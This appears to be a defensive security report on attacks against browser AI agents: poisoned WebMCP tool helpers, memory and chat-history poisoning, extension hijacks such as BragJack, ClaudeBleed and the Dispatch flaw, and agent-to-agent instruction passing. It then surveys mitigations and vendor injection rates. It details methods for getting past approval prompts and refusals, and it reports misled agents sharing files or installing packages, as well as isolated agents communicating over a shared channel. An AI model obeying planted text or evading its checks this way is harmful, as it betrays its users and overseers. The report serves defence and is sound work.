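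The researchers built Chord, a program that attacks tools automatically, to find out how many tools were vulnerable. For each legitimate tool, Chord used GPT-4o to write one malicious helper to run before it and another to run after it. A test agent then tried five tasks with each helper. A tool counted as vulnerable if the attack worked at least once. The researchers started with 281 tools from the two frameworks and tested the 66 they could set up without paid accounts or complicated outside systems.

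| Framework | Tools tested | Agent called the malicious helper | Harvesting worked | Polluting worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 37 | 27 | 27 | 22 |
| LlamaIndex | 29 | 23 | 21 | 23 |
| Total | 66 | 50 | 48 | 45 |

Counting a tool as vulnerable after a single success in five attempts favours the attacker, but success rates for most of the hijacked tools were well above that threshold. For these tools, the agent called helpers designed to run first at a median rate of 100 percent in both frameworks. For helpers designed to run afterwards, the median was 60 percent in LangChain and 80 percent in LlamaIndex.

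Li and colleagues also tried four existing defences on ten of the tools. In 78 percent of attempts without a defence, agents called the helpers designed to run first. With a defence, they did so in 60 to 77 percent. Each figure comes from at most 50 attempts, so even the largest drop could be due to chance. Several of these defences look for text that seems out of place, but a helper that prepares another tool's input seems to belong.

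Smaller models were harder to hijack. The hijacking rate for helpers designed to run first was 75 percent with GPT-4o but 26 percent with Llama-4-Scout, which often called tools in the wrong order or with invalid inputs. Part of the gap may arise because the researchers reused helpers from their GPT-4o tests. Still, the result is a reason not to treat Gemini Nano as a worst case, since a small model may be easier to fool but less able to finish a complicated attack.

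### What carries over to page tools

A model also chooses page tools by their names, descriptions and inputs, and it can pass one tool's result to the next, so page tools should have the same weakness. Li and colleagues tested only the two frameworks, but they expect the weakness in other systems that describe tools to a model this way.

An attacker can offer a page tool more easily than they can get a tool into a developer's pool, because any website can register a page tool for visiting agents. The website can also change the tool's description between visits, which makes reviewing it in advance less useful.

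It is harder to interfere with the agent's use of another site's tool. The study put all the tools in one pool, whereas a WebMCP agent gets the list of tools for a particular page. A helper on the forum could interfere with another site's tool only if the agent had both lists at once or carried the helper's result to the other site. The study's figure of 50 out of 66 is therefore not an estimate for page tools. The June tests by Lee, Chang and colleagues are closer to that case, but they involved tools on a single site.

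Polluting matters especially for action forgery because the attacker doesn't have to tell the agent to act. Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay an invoice, and the assistant first uses another site's tool to check the account number. If the tool returns the attacker's number, the assistant sends the requested payment to the attacker. A confirmation prompt would show an expected payment, so the user would have to notice the changed number.

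### What the site's logs show

After a forged payment, the bank may need to find out whether the customer made it. Its log will show the customer's session, a valid CSRF token and a request from the customer's own browser. An investigator looking into an ordinary CSRF attack can often check a request header that names the site the request came from, but in action forgery through the real page, that header names the bank.

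*Known Security Issues With WebMCP* (Nahas, 2025) describes the same problem in MCP-B, a browser extension that lets agents use a site's tools through the user's existing login. The site logs the agent's actions under the user's access, so its records do not show whether the user or the agent acted. This can also be a compliance problem, because some rules require organisations to record who performed an action.

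Nahas suggests, as one remedy, delegation under a standard called RFC 8693, which lets a program acting for a user have its own credential that identifies both the user and the program. The site could then log the agent's actions separately from the user's and give the agent fewer rights. But this works only if the agent uses that credential. An agent that clicks through a tab where the user is already logged in still uses the user's session.

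The agent's own history may help, if the agent keeps one and the investigator can get it. If the model runs on the user's computer, as Gemini Nano does, no model provider has a record of what the model read or answered.

### The signal for forms that an agent fills in

For page tools made from HTML forms, WebMCP gives sites a limited way to recognise an agent. *Declarative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026) explains that the browser sets the submission event's `agentInvoked` property to true when an agent has triggered the form, so the page's script can handle that submission differently. By default, the agent fills in the form and the user clicks Submit. If the developer adds the `toolautosubmit` attribute, calling the tool also submits the form.

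The property does not show who clicked Submit. Parker (2026), in *Early Feedback from the Angular Team*, found that its value is `true` even without `toolautosubmit`. Beaufort replied that the property indicates whether the browser's agent filled in the form. Parker suggested `agentPopulated` or `agentParticipated` as a more accurate name.

A site also can't safely assume that the user has checked a submitted form just because the form lacks `toolautosubmit`. According to the explainer *WebMCP declarative API*, the browser moves the focus to the submit button, and the agent "should" tell the user to check the form and submit it. An agent that can also click might press the button itself.

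The property is also available only to scripts in the page. The bank's server receives it only if the page's script adds it to the request, and an agent that can run scripts in the page could send a request without it.

The signal does not cover many of an agent's actions. The documentation describes it for forms that a site offers as tools, so a site cannot rely on it when an agent types and clicks in an ordinary form. Tools that a script registers, which made up nearly all registrations in Chrome's trial, do not have to involve a form submission. For those tools, the developer can make the function mark its own requests as coming from a tool call.

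Support for the form interface is still provisional. According to an unofficial guide to the Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft, the specification so far defines only the script-based interface. Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026) nevertheless also covers the form attributes.

Even a reliable signal would not distinguish a payment the user requested from one that a stranger's comment caused, because the agent fills in the form in both cases. An investigator would need to know what the user asked for and what the agent read before it acted, and the bank doesn't have that information. In the sample session, the bank wouldn't even get the signal, because it offers no page tools. If the shopping agent made a payment through the bank's own page, the log entry could look the same as if the user had made the payment by hand.

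## Trace what passes through memory, extensions and other agents

Closing a hostile page does not always end an attack. If the agent has stored text from the page, it may use that text days later on another site. An extension or a second agent can also send the agent commands when no hostile page is open. A threat model that covers only pairs of open tabs will miss these paths.

### False facts in the chat history

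Roesner and Kohlbrenner distinguish an agent's chat context (the current conversation) from its chat history (past conversations). Seven of the eight set-ups in the Washington tests saved the history. Users can generally open it through their vendor account, so closing the browser or deleting its cookies would probably not remove it. ChatGPT Atlas (with or without Agent Mode), Chrome with Gemini, and Comet also drew on the history when answering questions in another tab.

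Near the end of the tests, the researchers asked Comet for all the animals that Alice likes. It listed seven, which it had collected from past conversations and pages. An attacker could exploit this with a page on another domain that falsely says Alice likes monkeys. Once the user asks the agent to summarise that page, the false claim is in the history and the agent may repeat it later. The researchers saw agents combine facts from different pages, but they did not run this attack.

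The agent only has to read a page that contains a false statement, and the user's own question later brings the statement back. The page contains no instruction, so the attack does not need a prompt injection, and a model that ignored every command in a web page would still be exposed.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner give the example of a phishing page that imitates the user's bank and lists a false phone number. The agent may recognise the page as fraudulent while the user is looking at it. Weeks later, the number may be in the history without the warning signs around it, and the agent may offer it when the user asks how to call the bank. Atlas confused two tabs that the researchers had labelled for it, which is some evidence that agents lose track of sources in this way. But the agents used history inconsistently, so it's unclear how often the false number would come up.

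### Instructions that wait in memory

Some agents also save notes, such as the user's preferences, and load them into later conversations. An attacker who uses a hostile page to add an instruction to these notes may be able to influence those conversations even if the user never visits the page again.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes six classes of attack on agent memory. In one, a page contains an instruction for the agent to save a false preference, for example that the user wants to skip the second step of a login. In later sessions, the agent treats this as the user's choice. In another, the planted instruction is to save something only if the user says "yes". The agent asks an ordinary question, the user agrees, and the agent records a permission the user never meant to give.

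*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of attack, traces an instruction from an email that an agent using the Letta memory system stored in its first session. Letta kept the instruction in a block of notes that it always shows to the model. The instruction was still there, in the first block listed, just before session 20. The trace shows that the text lasted and would reach the model, but not that the model would obey it.

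Searching the memory for suspicious entries may not find everything that reaches the model. In another *MemoryDojo* trace, from a system called Memora, a search returned 12 facts, none of them the poisoned entry. Memora then added seven past episodes linked to those facts, one of which contained the attacker's text.

A stored instruction can stay inactive until the agent opens a page that triggers it. *MemVenom* (2026) studies web agents that search their memory using what they currently see, including screenshots. The attacker designs the poisoned memory so that the agent recalls it only on a page with a particular trigger. A tester who plants text and checks only the agent's next few actions could therefore wrongly conclude that the attack had failed.

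Memory can leak data as well as store false instructions. The survey *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026) cites earlier research showing that attackers can get agents to reveal sensitive data held in memory. It adds that several users or services often share one memory, so agents may reuse a single poisoned entry many times. If an agent has memory, the list of site pairs needs to include that memory as a source, because it may still hold a bank balance after the user closes the bank tab.

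### Why removing a tool left its instruction behind

Text can also outlast its source within a single conversation. In *WebMCP-Phalanx*, Lee and colleagues tested whether removing a page's tool when the agent left that page would stop an attack carried in the tool's result. The agent called a tool on page A and then moved to page B. The tool's result contained an instruction to make a bank transfer.

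| Condition | Attack success rate | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 95% |
| Tool removed | 70% | 80% |
| Tool removed and its earlier output invalidated | 0% | 100% |
| No attack | 0% | 100% |

The percentages appear to come from 20 runs per condition, so the drop from 80 to 70 percent would be a difference of two runs, which could easily be chance.

Removing the tool made so little difference because it only prevented future calls. The tool's earlier result was still in the conversation history that the model works from, so the attack did not need to call the tool again.

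In the more successful defence, the system invalidated the trust label on the tool's output when it removed the tool, so the agent no longer treated the old text as trusted. The attack succeeded in none of the 20 runs, but that is still compatible with a true success rate of almost 14 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. This condition also used the rest of the researchers' framework, including a second model that checks suspicious text, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from invalidating the output alone.

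In the runs that failed after the tool's removal, the agent believed the old text's claim about an audit, stopped working on the payment, and asked the user to confirm a transfer that the attacker had made up. Asking the user is normally a safeguard, but here the attacker's text had prompted the question, and a user who trusted the agent might well have said yes.

The two pages seem to have been views within one web application, which changes the screen without loading a new page. WebMCP tools stay registered in such an application until a full reload, so the researchers had to remove them. The rates may differ for two separate sites, but the cause should be the same. In the sample session, closing the forum tab removes the forum's two page tools, but every post the assistant has read stays in its conversation.

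### BragJack and the trusted page

An extension may be able to command an agent directly, without planting text for the agent to read. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) describes one such attack, BragJack, which the security company Forever Security demonstrated on five products.

In both Chrome and Comet, the model runs on the company's servers, while a component inside the browser can take actions such as viewing the screen, opening files or acting on pages. The component accepts commands from only one web page, which is on gemini.google.com for Chrome and perplexity.ai for Comet. Extensions are not supposed to control this component, but they can change web pages. The researchers' extension inserted its own code into the trusted page and sent commands from there.

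The extension needed two common permissions. One lets an extension change web pages, as ad blockers do. The other, `declarativeNetRequest`, lets it alter the browser's network traffic.

| Product | What the extension could reach | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome with Gemini Live | Local files, camera, microphone, screenshots | CVE-2026-0628; Google fixed it in version 143.0.7499.192 in January |
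| Comet | The agent, local files, browsing history, screenshots | No CVE |
| Edge | The agent | CVE-2026-55945; Microsoft fixed it in version 150.0.4078.48 on 2 July |
| Opera Neon | The agent | No CVE |
| Claude in Chrome | The agent | No CVE |

Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome have no CVE (an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws) for users to check their version against, and the findings for those products are based on Forever Security's own account. All five attacks were demonstrations, and each required the user to have the attacker's extension installed. The article mentions a single click in one place and no clicks in another, so it is safer to assume the attack needs none.

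Hijacking an agent could give a browser extension access it doesn't have on its own. An extension with access to every website can already read a bank page, but it normally can't reach local files or the camera, which an agent might be able to. An extension that can only change the agent's trusted page could use the agent to act on other sites.

The Edge result is surprising because Copilot could not act on pages in the Washington tests. Microsoft may have added the ability since February, or the extension may have reached functions that the chat does not offer, as Varonis did by running a command from within the Copilot website. An ordinary page cannot do this, but BragJack shows that an extension can. A "cannot" entry in an agent's inventory should therefore account for what an extension could make the agent's software do.

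### The findings on Claude in Chrome

The July findings on Claude in Chrome followed an incomplete fix for an earlier flaw. In April, LayerX reported that Claude's extension accepted messages from any script running on claude.ai without checking where the script came from, a flaw it named ClaudeBleed. LayerX's test extension declared no special permissions, only a script to run on that site, yet it could send Claude any prompt. It got Claude to share a Google Drive file with an outsider, copy private code from GitHub, and send email. When Claude asked for confirmation, the test extension kept answering yes until Claude went ahead.

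Anthropic released version 1.0.70 on 6 May with extra approval steps. LayerX got around them by opening Claude's side panel in the mode where Claude acts without asking, even if the user had chosen to approve each action.

In July, The Hacker News (2026) reported a related flaw found by Manifold Security. By then, Anthropic had limited outside requests to nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. Clicking a specific button on claude.ai started a task. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude's extension did not check. Another extension that could run scripts on claude.ai could start a task by creating the button and clicking it with a script.

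In the default mode at the time, the user had to approve the task before Claude read anything, but in "Act without asking" mode the task ran immediately. Manifold had reported the problem in May, in version 1.0.72. The Hacker News found the same unprotected code in version 1.0.80, and there was no fix as of 14 July. The attack worked whether the panel used Opus, Sonnet or Fable, because the flaw was in the extension's code, not the model.

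The limit of nine tasks is an improvement because an attacker can no longer choose the prompt. LayerX also found that a script on claude.ai could not read Claude's side panel, so starting the Gmail task would not by itself give the attacker the mail. But an attacker could first plant an instruction in an email to the user, then use the forged click to have Claude read it, which would let the attacker control when the prompt injection happens.

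It is unclear whether Anthropic has since fixed these flaws. Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, wrote in September that ClaudeBleed was closed, but named only the partial fix and did not mention Manifold's finding. An analyst should test the current version before recording either flaw as fixed.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that, when Claude approves its own actions, a classifier compares each one with the user's original request. Anthropic's latest tests covered attacks that hide instructions in web content. With the classifier and a detector for planted instructions, no attack succeeded against Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, and 0.3 percent succeeded against Fable 5. But if another extension forges the request itself, the resulting action will match it, so the classifier may not block it.

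### Text that one agent leaves for another

There appears to be no published test of attacks on several agents sharing one browser session, although people do run agents this way. *TrEnv-X* (2025), a system for running many agents on shared servers, lets several agents (ten, for example) use the same browser, each in its own tabs. It adds no security isolation between the agents' connections, so keeping the tabs separate seems to depend on each agent using only its own. Evidence for attacks between agents therefore has to come from related settings.

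In the sample session, the two agents can pass text through the mailbox. Suppose the user has shared the mailbox tab with the assistant:

1. A stranger posts gift ideas on the forum, with an instruction about a payment among them.
2. The user asks the assistant to save the ideas as an email draft, and the assistant copies the instruction along with the rest.
3. The next day, the shopping agent searches the mailbox for a discount code and reads the draft.
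4. The shopping agent takes the instruction for a note by the user and opens the bank's payment form.

The assistant only did what the user asked, and the shopping agent never visited the forum. Because the text was saved in a draft, a check on the shopping agent would find that the instruction came from the user's own mailbox, which looks more trustworthy than a stranger's post.

The inventory should list each place where one agent can leave text for another, or for itself, and how long the text stays there. If the assistant also has a stored memory, the sample session has at least these:

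| Place | Who can put text there | Who may read it later | When it goes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's conversation | The user and any page the assistant reads | Assistant | When the user starts a new conversation |
| Assistant's stored memory | The assistant, using text from any page | Assistant | When someone deletes the entry |
| Webmail drafts | The user and both agents | Both agents | When someone deletes the draft |
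| Forum thread | Anyone with an account | Both agents | When the forum removes the post |
| Open bank form | The user and both agents | Both agents | When someone submits or closes it |

Research on other multi-agent systems shows that instructions can spread between agents. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) reviews several of these studies. In one, a malicious prompt copied itself across connected agents. In another, agents that had adopted a goal persuaded others to write it into their own memory. But these studies either start from an agent the attacker already controls or have no attacker aiming at a particular agent. They also count how many agents carry the text, so they can't be used to estimate how often a shopping agent would act on a draft that another company's assistant had saved. Agents may also find channels that nobody planned. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models,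 found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated over a shared channel.

Private data can leave by the same route. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) gives the example of an accounting agent that reads payroll data, a finance agent that writes a report, and a sales agent that sends it. The sales agent may not detect that the report contains salaries, because it never had access to the payroll system. The example is an illustration, not a test result, but it shows why checking each agent separately is not enough. An agent that can read private mail but cannot send data out would pass Willison's three-part test on its own, but would fail it when paired with a second agent that reads and sends its drafts.

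### Borrowed authority

An agent with few rights can also get one with more rights to act for it. In the sample session, the browser withholds the bank tab from the assistant until the user shares it, but the shopping agent can open the bank at any time. An assistant misled by a forum post cannot make a payment itself, but it can save a payment request as a draft, which the shopping agent may then carry out. The bank account is therefore at risk even while the browser keeps the assistant out of the bank tab.

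An extension can also gain the assistant's authority. The shopping extension can run scripts on every website, including the assistant maker's. If the assistant accepts commands from that website, as several real products do, the extension could command the assistant much as BragJack did. It could then use the webmail and forum tools, which only the assistant can call, and perhaps access local files.

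The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) reports a test close to this case. Dispatch lets users send tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop, an agent that can run commands on the user's computer. Forever Security found that Dispatch also accepted tasks from an ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai, so an extension running a script on that site could send tasks as the user.

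In the test, the script sent four prompts asking Claude to install a software package. Claude hesitated because it did not recognise the package, but went ahead after a follow-up message that appeared to come from the user. The approval prompts were in the web page the extension controlled, and the script clicked any "Allow" button once a second. The package then opened the Calculator app, a harmless stand-in for stealing files or installing a backdoor.

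This test shows what can happen when the stronger agent accepts a request because of the channel it arrived through. It also shows that an approval prompt gives no protection if the program requesting the action can click the button itself. For each agent, the inventory should therefore record where approval prompts appear and which other programs can click there. The weaker party in the test was an extension following a script, so the result does not show how often one AI agent would try to use another.

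Anthropic told the researchers on 13 October that it planned to retire Dispatch by the end of the month. In early November the researchers said the flaw still worked, and according to Anthropic's help page, some existing users could keep the feature for now. The researchers say an extension could also reach Claude Desktop on a second computer signed in to the same account, such as a work laptop, but they have not demonstrated this. If they are right, the inventory should also include agents on the user's other devices, not just those in the browser.

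### Changes made after a check

Two agents working in the same tab can interfere with each other without exchanging messages. Suppose the user has shared the bank tab and asks the assistant to pay an invoice. The assistant fills in the form, checks the account number against the invoice, and asks the user to approve the payment. While the user is reading the question, the shopping agent changes the account number in the form. The user approves the payment the assistant described, but the assistant submits the form with the changed account number.

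Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, because something changes between the check and the action that relies on it. The shopping agent may have followed a planted instruction or filled in the wrong tab by mistake. In the mint.security tests, agents could type into tabs the user wasn't looking at, so the user might not see the change. The risk is probably small for someone who runs one agent at a time, but a scheduled task can start while another agent is working.

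LayerX's tests on Claude in Chrome provide the closest evidence. Claude had refused to share some company files outside the organisation. The researchers' extension then removed warning words such as "private" from the page, renamed the "Share" button "Request feedback" and asked Claude to click it. Claude clicked the button and shared the file. The test shows that an agent's check can fail when other software can rewrite the page. It does not cover a change between a check and a click, because the extension changed the page before Claude looked at it.

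After a payment like the one in the example, the assistant's history would show the correct account number, because the assistant read the form before the change, but the bank's log would show the attacker's. An investigator would need the shopping agent's history to explain the difference.

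## Limit which sites, tools and actions an agent can reach

An assistant summarising a forum thread does not need access to the user's bank account. If it has no access, a stranger cannot use a forum post to make it send a payment. This kind of limit works even when the model fails to recognise an attack, so it makes sense to set limits before adding defences that rely on the model's judgement. However, each limit also prevents some legitimate work.

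### From the whole session down to one tool

The table starts with the broadest limits, because a decision about the whole session can make later decisions about tabs and tools unnecessary.

| Limit | Attack path it closes | What it leaves open | Work it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate browser profile with no logins | Theft from the user's accounts and forged actions on them | Anything the user types there; false facts on pages | Tasks that need an account |
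| One agent per session | One agent misusing another's rights or changing its forms | Everything the remaining agent can do alone | Using two agents on the same tabs |
| Permission for each tab | Reading or acting in tabs the user has not shared | Data already in the conversation; frames in a shared tab | Little, though the user has to share each tab |
| Blocked categories of site | Theft from the listed sites and forged actions on them | Sites missing from the list | All agent tasks on those sites |
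| Page tools exposed only to named origins | Other websites calling the tool | A misled agent calling the tool | Use by partner sites that the owner has not named |

A new browser profile has its own cookies, so an agent that runs there starts without the user's logins. This matters most for products that have no logged-out mode. Zenity Labs found that the early version of Claude in Chrome had none. ChatGPT Atlas had one, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that its logged-in state was a persistent setting. A user who turned it on for one task would have to remember to turn it off.

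If a task needs one account, the user can log in to only that account in the new profile. An agent that sorts mail there can still leak the mail, but it has no open bank login to misuse. Giving an agent access to a mailbox is risky because other sites send login codes and password-reset links there. The attack on Comet that Brave described used such a code.

Profiles separate only what the browser stores. If the user signs in to the same assistant in two profiles, the assistant may draw on the chat history in the user's vendor account in both. Two agents in different profiles can also pass text to each other if both can open the same mailbox. Keeping agents apart therefore requires separate accounts as well as separate profiles.

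In the sample session, the best single change would be to move the shopping extension to a profile where the user logs in only to shops. The extension could then no longer reach the bank, the mailbox or the assistant maker's website through the user's main profile. Any other extension that can run scripts on the assistant maker's website needs the same attention, even if it has no agent.

Even if each tab requires its own permission, the assistant keeps what it has already read. Starting a new conversation after a mailbox task helps, unless the product uses past chats or stored memory.

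Anthropic blocks some categories of sensitive sites, such as banking, while Chrome asks the user before its agent goes to a sensitive site on a list. Blocking is stronger, but it also prevents harmless tasks such as checking a payment against an invoice. Either measure has to apply to the address where the browser ends up, because a page can redirect the agent, as in LayerX's attack.

### How Chrome decides which sites a task needs

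With tab permissions, the user decides what the agent may reach. Google's Agent Origin Sets are meant to make that decision in software for each task. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes the design on behalf of Chrome's security team:

1. The planner, which is the model that reads pages and chooses the next step, proposes an origin to visit.
2. A separate gating function decides whether that origin is relevant to the user's task. It does not see any untrusted web content.
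3. An approved origin joins one of two sets. The agent may only read *read-only* origins, but it may also click and type on *read-writable* ones.
4. The browser withholds content from all other origins, including frames inside an approved page.
5. Before each action, another model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the action serves the user's goal. It sees a description of the action but not the page, and it can veto the action.

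After a veto, the planner gets feedback and tries again. If it fails repeatedly, it can hand the task back to the user. The planner may also use pages the user has explicitly shared, but it still cannot add an origin without the gating function's approval. If a page sends the browser to a new origin by itself, the critic checks that move too.

The two sets reduce the number of site pairs an analyst has to consider. If an agent can read r origins and write on w of them, r × w pairs remain out of the n² for all n open sites. Comparing a bank payment with an invoice in the mailbox leaves no pairs, because the agent reads two sites and writes on neither. Answering a forum question with a booking reference from the mailbox leaves two, from the mailbox to the forum and from the forum to itself. This task requires the agent to carry data from the mailbox to the forum, so the sets cannot stop an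 attacker from using that route to extract other mail.

To prevent leaks through web addresses, Chrome also has a fixed rule that limits addresses written by the model to known, public ones. The rule would stop an agent from putting a name into an invented address, but it probably wouldn't stop the leaks in *AgentTell*, which came from the agent's choice between ordinary links.

Chrome's first version simplified this design by tracking only the read-writable set, so it limited where the agent could act but not what it could read. This may be why Chrome with Gemini read frames from other sites in the Washington tests a few weeks later, though those tests did not examine origin sets directly. An analyst should test whether the current version hides unrelated frames before recording that the agent cannot read them.

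Roesner and Kohlbrenner write that it is unclear how Chrome determines whether an origin is relevant, or how well that decision withstands malicious input. Parker had already addressed part of the concern about malicious input: the gating function does not read web pages, so a page cannot give it instructions directly. But the planner does read web pages and decides which origins to propose, so a hostile page could lead it to propose a site whose name sounds relevant. In *WebMCP-Phalanx*, an attacker similarly got past a second model by moving the lure from a tool's description into its name.

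Parker explains what the gating function is for but not how it decides what is relevant or how often it is wrong. Google does offer up to $20,000 to researchers who demonstrate a breach of these boundaries.

A critic that sees only the proposed action may approve an invoice payment even when another site's tool has supplied the wrong account number, because the payment still serves the user's stated goal.

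### Google's advice to other agent builders

Extensions do not automatically get Chrome's protections for Gemini. In June 2026, Google (2026) published advice for developers of agents that use WebMCP and run in an extension or in a frame from another origin. The advice is voluntary, but Google says it may update the Chrome Web Store's policies as it learns more about agents.

The advice separates deterministic guardrails, which behave the same way every time, from probabilistic ones, which depend on a model. There are three clear examples of the first kind:

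- **Limit the origins** that the agent can interact with to those the task needs.
- **Limit the length of tool results**, and reject any that are too long. A long result gives an attacker more room for instructions and may push earlier text out of the model's context.
- **Ask the user to confirm actions**, and assume that a tool changes something unless its description or hints clearly say otherwise.

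Google also lists a fourth, telling the model what WebMCP's untrusted-content hint means. That seems misplaced, since a model may ignore the explanation.

Among the probabilistic measures, the advice gives the most detail on spotlighting, which means marking untrusted text so that the model treats it as data. A builder can put the text between special markers, which adds little overhead, but an attacker who guesses the closing marker can make the rest of the text look trusted. The alternative is to encode the text in Base64, which stops an attacker from faking a marker but makes the text about a third longer. The model also has to decode the text to use it, and could still obey instructions it finds there.

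Google also recommends a classifier that scans pages and tool descriptions before the agent calls any tool, and then scans each tool's result. If the classifier detects an injection, the agent should receive an error instead of the text. A critic can compare the planned tool call with the user's request. It can also check that the agent gives a tool personal information only when the tool strictly needs it, which would help with tools that request more information than they need, like the dress search in Huang's example.

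Site owners can help by keeping tools narrow. Chrome for Developers suggests at most 1,500 characters for a tool's result and 30 for its name. A malicious site can ignore these recommendations, so an agent that relies on such limits has to enforce its own.

### When a confirmation prompt helps

Some tasks need access to a sensitive site, where access limits cannot distinguish a payment the user wants from a forged one. A confirmation prompt lets the user decide whether to approve the payment. Such prompts work best when they are rare and the user can answer them from what they already know.

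Chrome asks the user for confirmation before its agent visits a bank's site. A user who asked for a summary of a forum thread knows that the bank has nothing to do with it. A fixed list of sites determines when Chrome asks, so a hostile page cannot prevent the question by manipulating the model. Chrome also asks before the agent signs in with a saved password, and the model has no direct access to the password.

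The later check is weaker because recognising a consequential action can require a model's judgement. Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase, payment or message, and either ask permission or have the user complete the step. Having the user complete the step is usually safer than asking permission, since the user then sees the actual form and not only the agent's account of it.

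Users pay less attention to permission prompts when they see them often. Suppose an agent shows 40 prompts a day and one in 10,000 results from an attack. The user will see a malicious prompt about every 250 days, after approving nearly 10,000 legitimate ones. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite studies from 2007 to 2010, including one on browsers' phishing warnings. These studies found that people do not reliably notice or act on warnings and that repeated prompts lead to less secure behaviour. They predate browser agents, but an agent that asks for permission at every step makes users even more accustomed to clicking "Allow".

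Tired users may also turn the prompts off. Zenity Labs raised this concern about Claude in Chrome, which in the tested version asked users to approve a new plan at the start of every interaction. Approving a plan takes fewer clicks than approving each action, and the plan lists the sites that Claude expects to visit, so a user could notice an unexpected bank site. But the user approves the plan before either the user or the agent knows what the pages contain.

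One remedy is to ask only when data or a command crosses from one site to another. Researchers can measure how many approvals such a design needs, as they have for SPIDES and SOPGuard. For the invoice payment in the sample session, a useful prompt might read:

> Pay €240.00 to the account ending 7731 at bank.example? The amount comes from your message. The account number comes from a post on forum.example.

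The last sentence gives the user the best chance of catching the attack, because the rest of the prompt matches what the user requested. For a message or a post, the prompt would need to show the exact text, the site it will go to, who can read it, and any part that came from another site.

The approval prompt should also show the values in the form that the agent is about to submit, because a misled agent's summary may be wrong. If anything in the form changes after the prompt appears, the approval should lapse.

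The Dispatch test showed that it also matters who can press the button. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that browsers reserve certain sensitive actions for real users, for example through a secure interface that other software cannot operate. WebMCP's draft has a more limited feature, `requestUserInteraction()`, which lets a tool request the user's input while it runs. A bank could use it to ask the customer its own question, but this protects the customer only if the agent cannot answer.

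### What the vendors' injection rates measure

Models now obey planted text at low rates, which might make these limits seem unnecessary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports a test of 110 browser scenarios with ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts (2.64 percent) succeeded, across 10 of the scenarios. With Anthropic's auto mode, which combines a detector for planted instructions with a classifier that checks actions, none succeeded.

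A newer model is not always harder to mislead. Without safeguards, Sonnet 5 obeyed 0.28 percent of the attempts, fewer than Fable 5.1 did. Of the 29 successful attempts against Fable 5.1, 21 came in sessions where a safety classifier had handed the work to another Claude model, nearly always the older Opus 4.8. An inventory should therefore list any fallback model as well as the one the user selected.

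Comparable figures from other companies are harder to find. When VentureBeat compared what vendors had published around the releases of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, OpenAI had given a single score for known attacks on connectors, which link its model to outside services, and Google had published no injection rate for Gemini 3. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the successor's system card, which includes results on prompt injection.

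No attack succeeded in Anthropic's test, which is good evidence that auto mode stops this particular set of attacks. Even if the 110 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, which they were not, the true success rate could be as high as 2.7 percent of scenarios at the 95 percent confidence level. Anthropic developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and reused them without adapting them to Fable 5.1 or to auto mode. In November 2025, by contrast, Anthropic had tested its Chrome extension against an adaptive attacker that combined many known techniques.

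The same system card shows that an attack's success rate depends on the attacker as well as the model. In the card's coding tests, Gray Swan, an outside security firm, first used an automated attacker that succeeded in 2.05 percent of attempts against Fable 5.1 with the injection detector switched on. A stronger version, trained for longer, succeeded in 12.80 percent. Anthropic considers this test highly permissive because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios it was tested on. Coding agents also differ from browser agents, so the figures do not predict a browser rate.

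A low success rate can also add up to many victims, because one message can reach many agents. If an attacker emails 100,000 people whose agents read their mail, and one agent in 1,000 obeys, about 100 users are affected. Their losses depend on what their agents can reach. An agent that can read the mailbox but can't write anywhere gives the attacker much less than one that can also open the user's bank site.

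OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, The Decoder reports. But even a perfect score on an injection test would leave some of the earlier attack paths open. Such a test does not cover private facts that an agent reveals without an attacker, or commands that a hostile extension sends it directly. It also provides little information about an agent whose own aims differ from the user's. In all of these cases, moving the shopping agent out of the user's main profile keeps it away from the bank login there.

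## Track where data came from before the agent acts

To pay an invoice that arrived by email, an agent needs access to both the mailbox and the bank. Access limits can't keep the two sites apart during that task, so a stranger's email could still influence the payment. Information-flow control is meant for such cases, and it works by labelling data with its origin and permitted readers, then checking the labels before each action. Ordinary software can do the checking, so the wording of an email can't cause a check to be skipped.

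### One model reads and another acts

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant's work between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the process runs as follows:

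1. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email.
2. The controller stores the text in a variable and gives the privileged model only the variable's name.
3. The privileged model requests a summary of that variable, and the controller sends the actual text to the quarantined model.
4. The controller stores the summary in a second variable and, when the privileged model tells it to, shows the summary to the user.

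An instruction in the email never reaches the model that could act on it. The summary must also stay hidden from that model, because the email may cause the quarantined model to repeat the instruction in its summary. The one exception Willison allows is an answer that must come from a fixed set of categories, since the controller can check that it does before passing it on.

The second model in *WebMCP-Phalanx* also had no tools, but it judged whether text was hostile. Willison's pattern doesn't depend on that judgement, because free text never reaches the privileged model.

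Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text through undoes the protection. An attacker could also use a summary to trick the user into pasting private data into the attacker's website.

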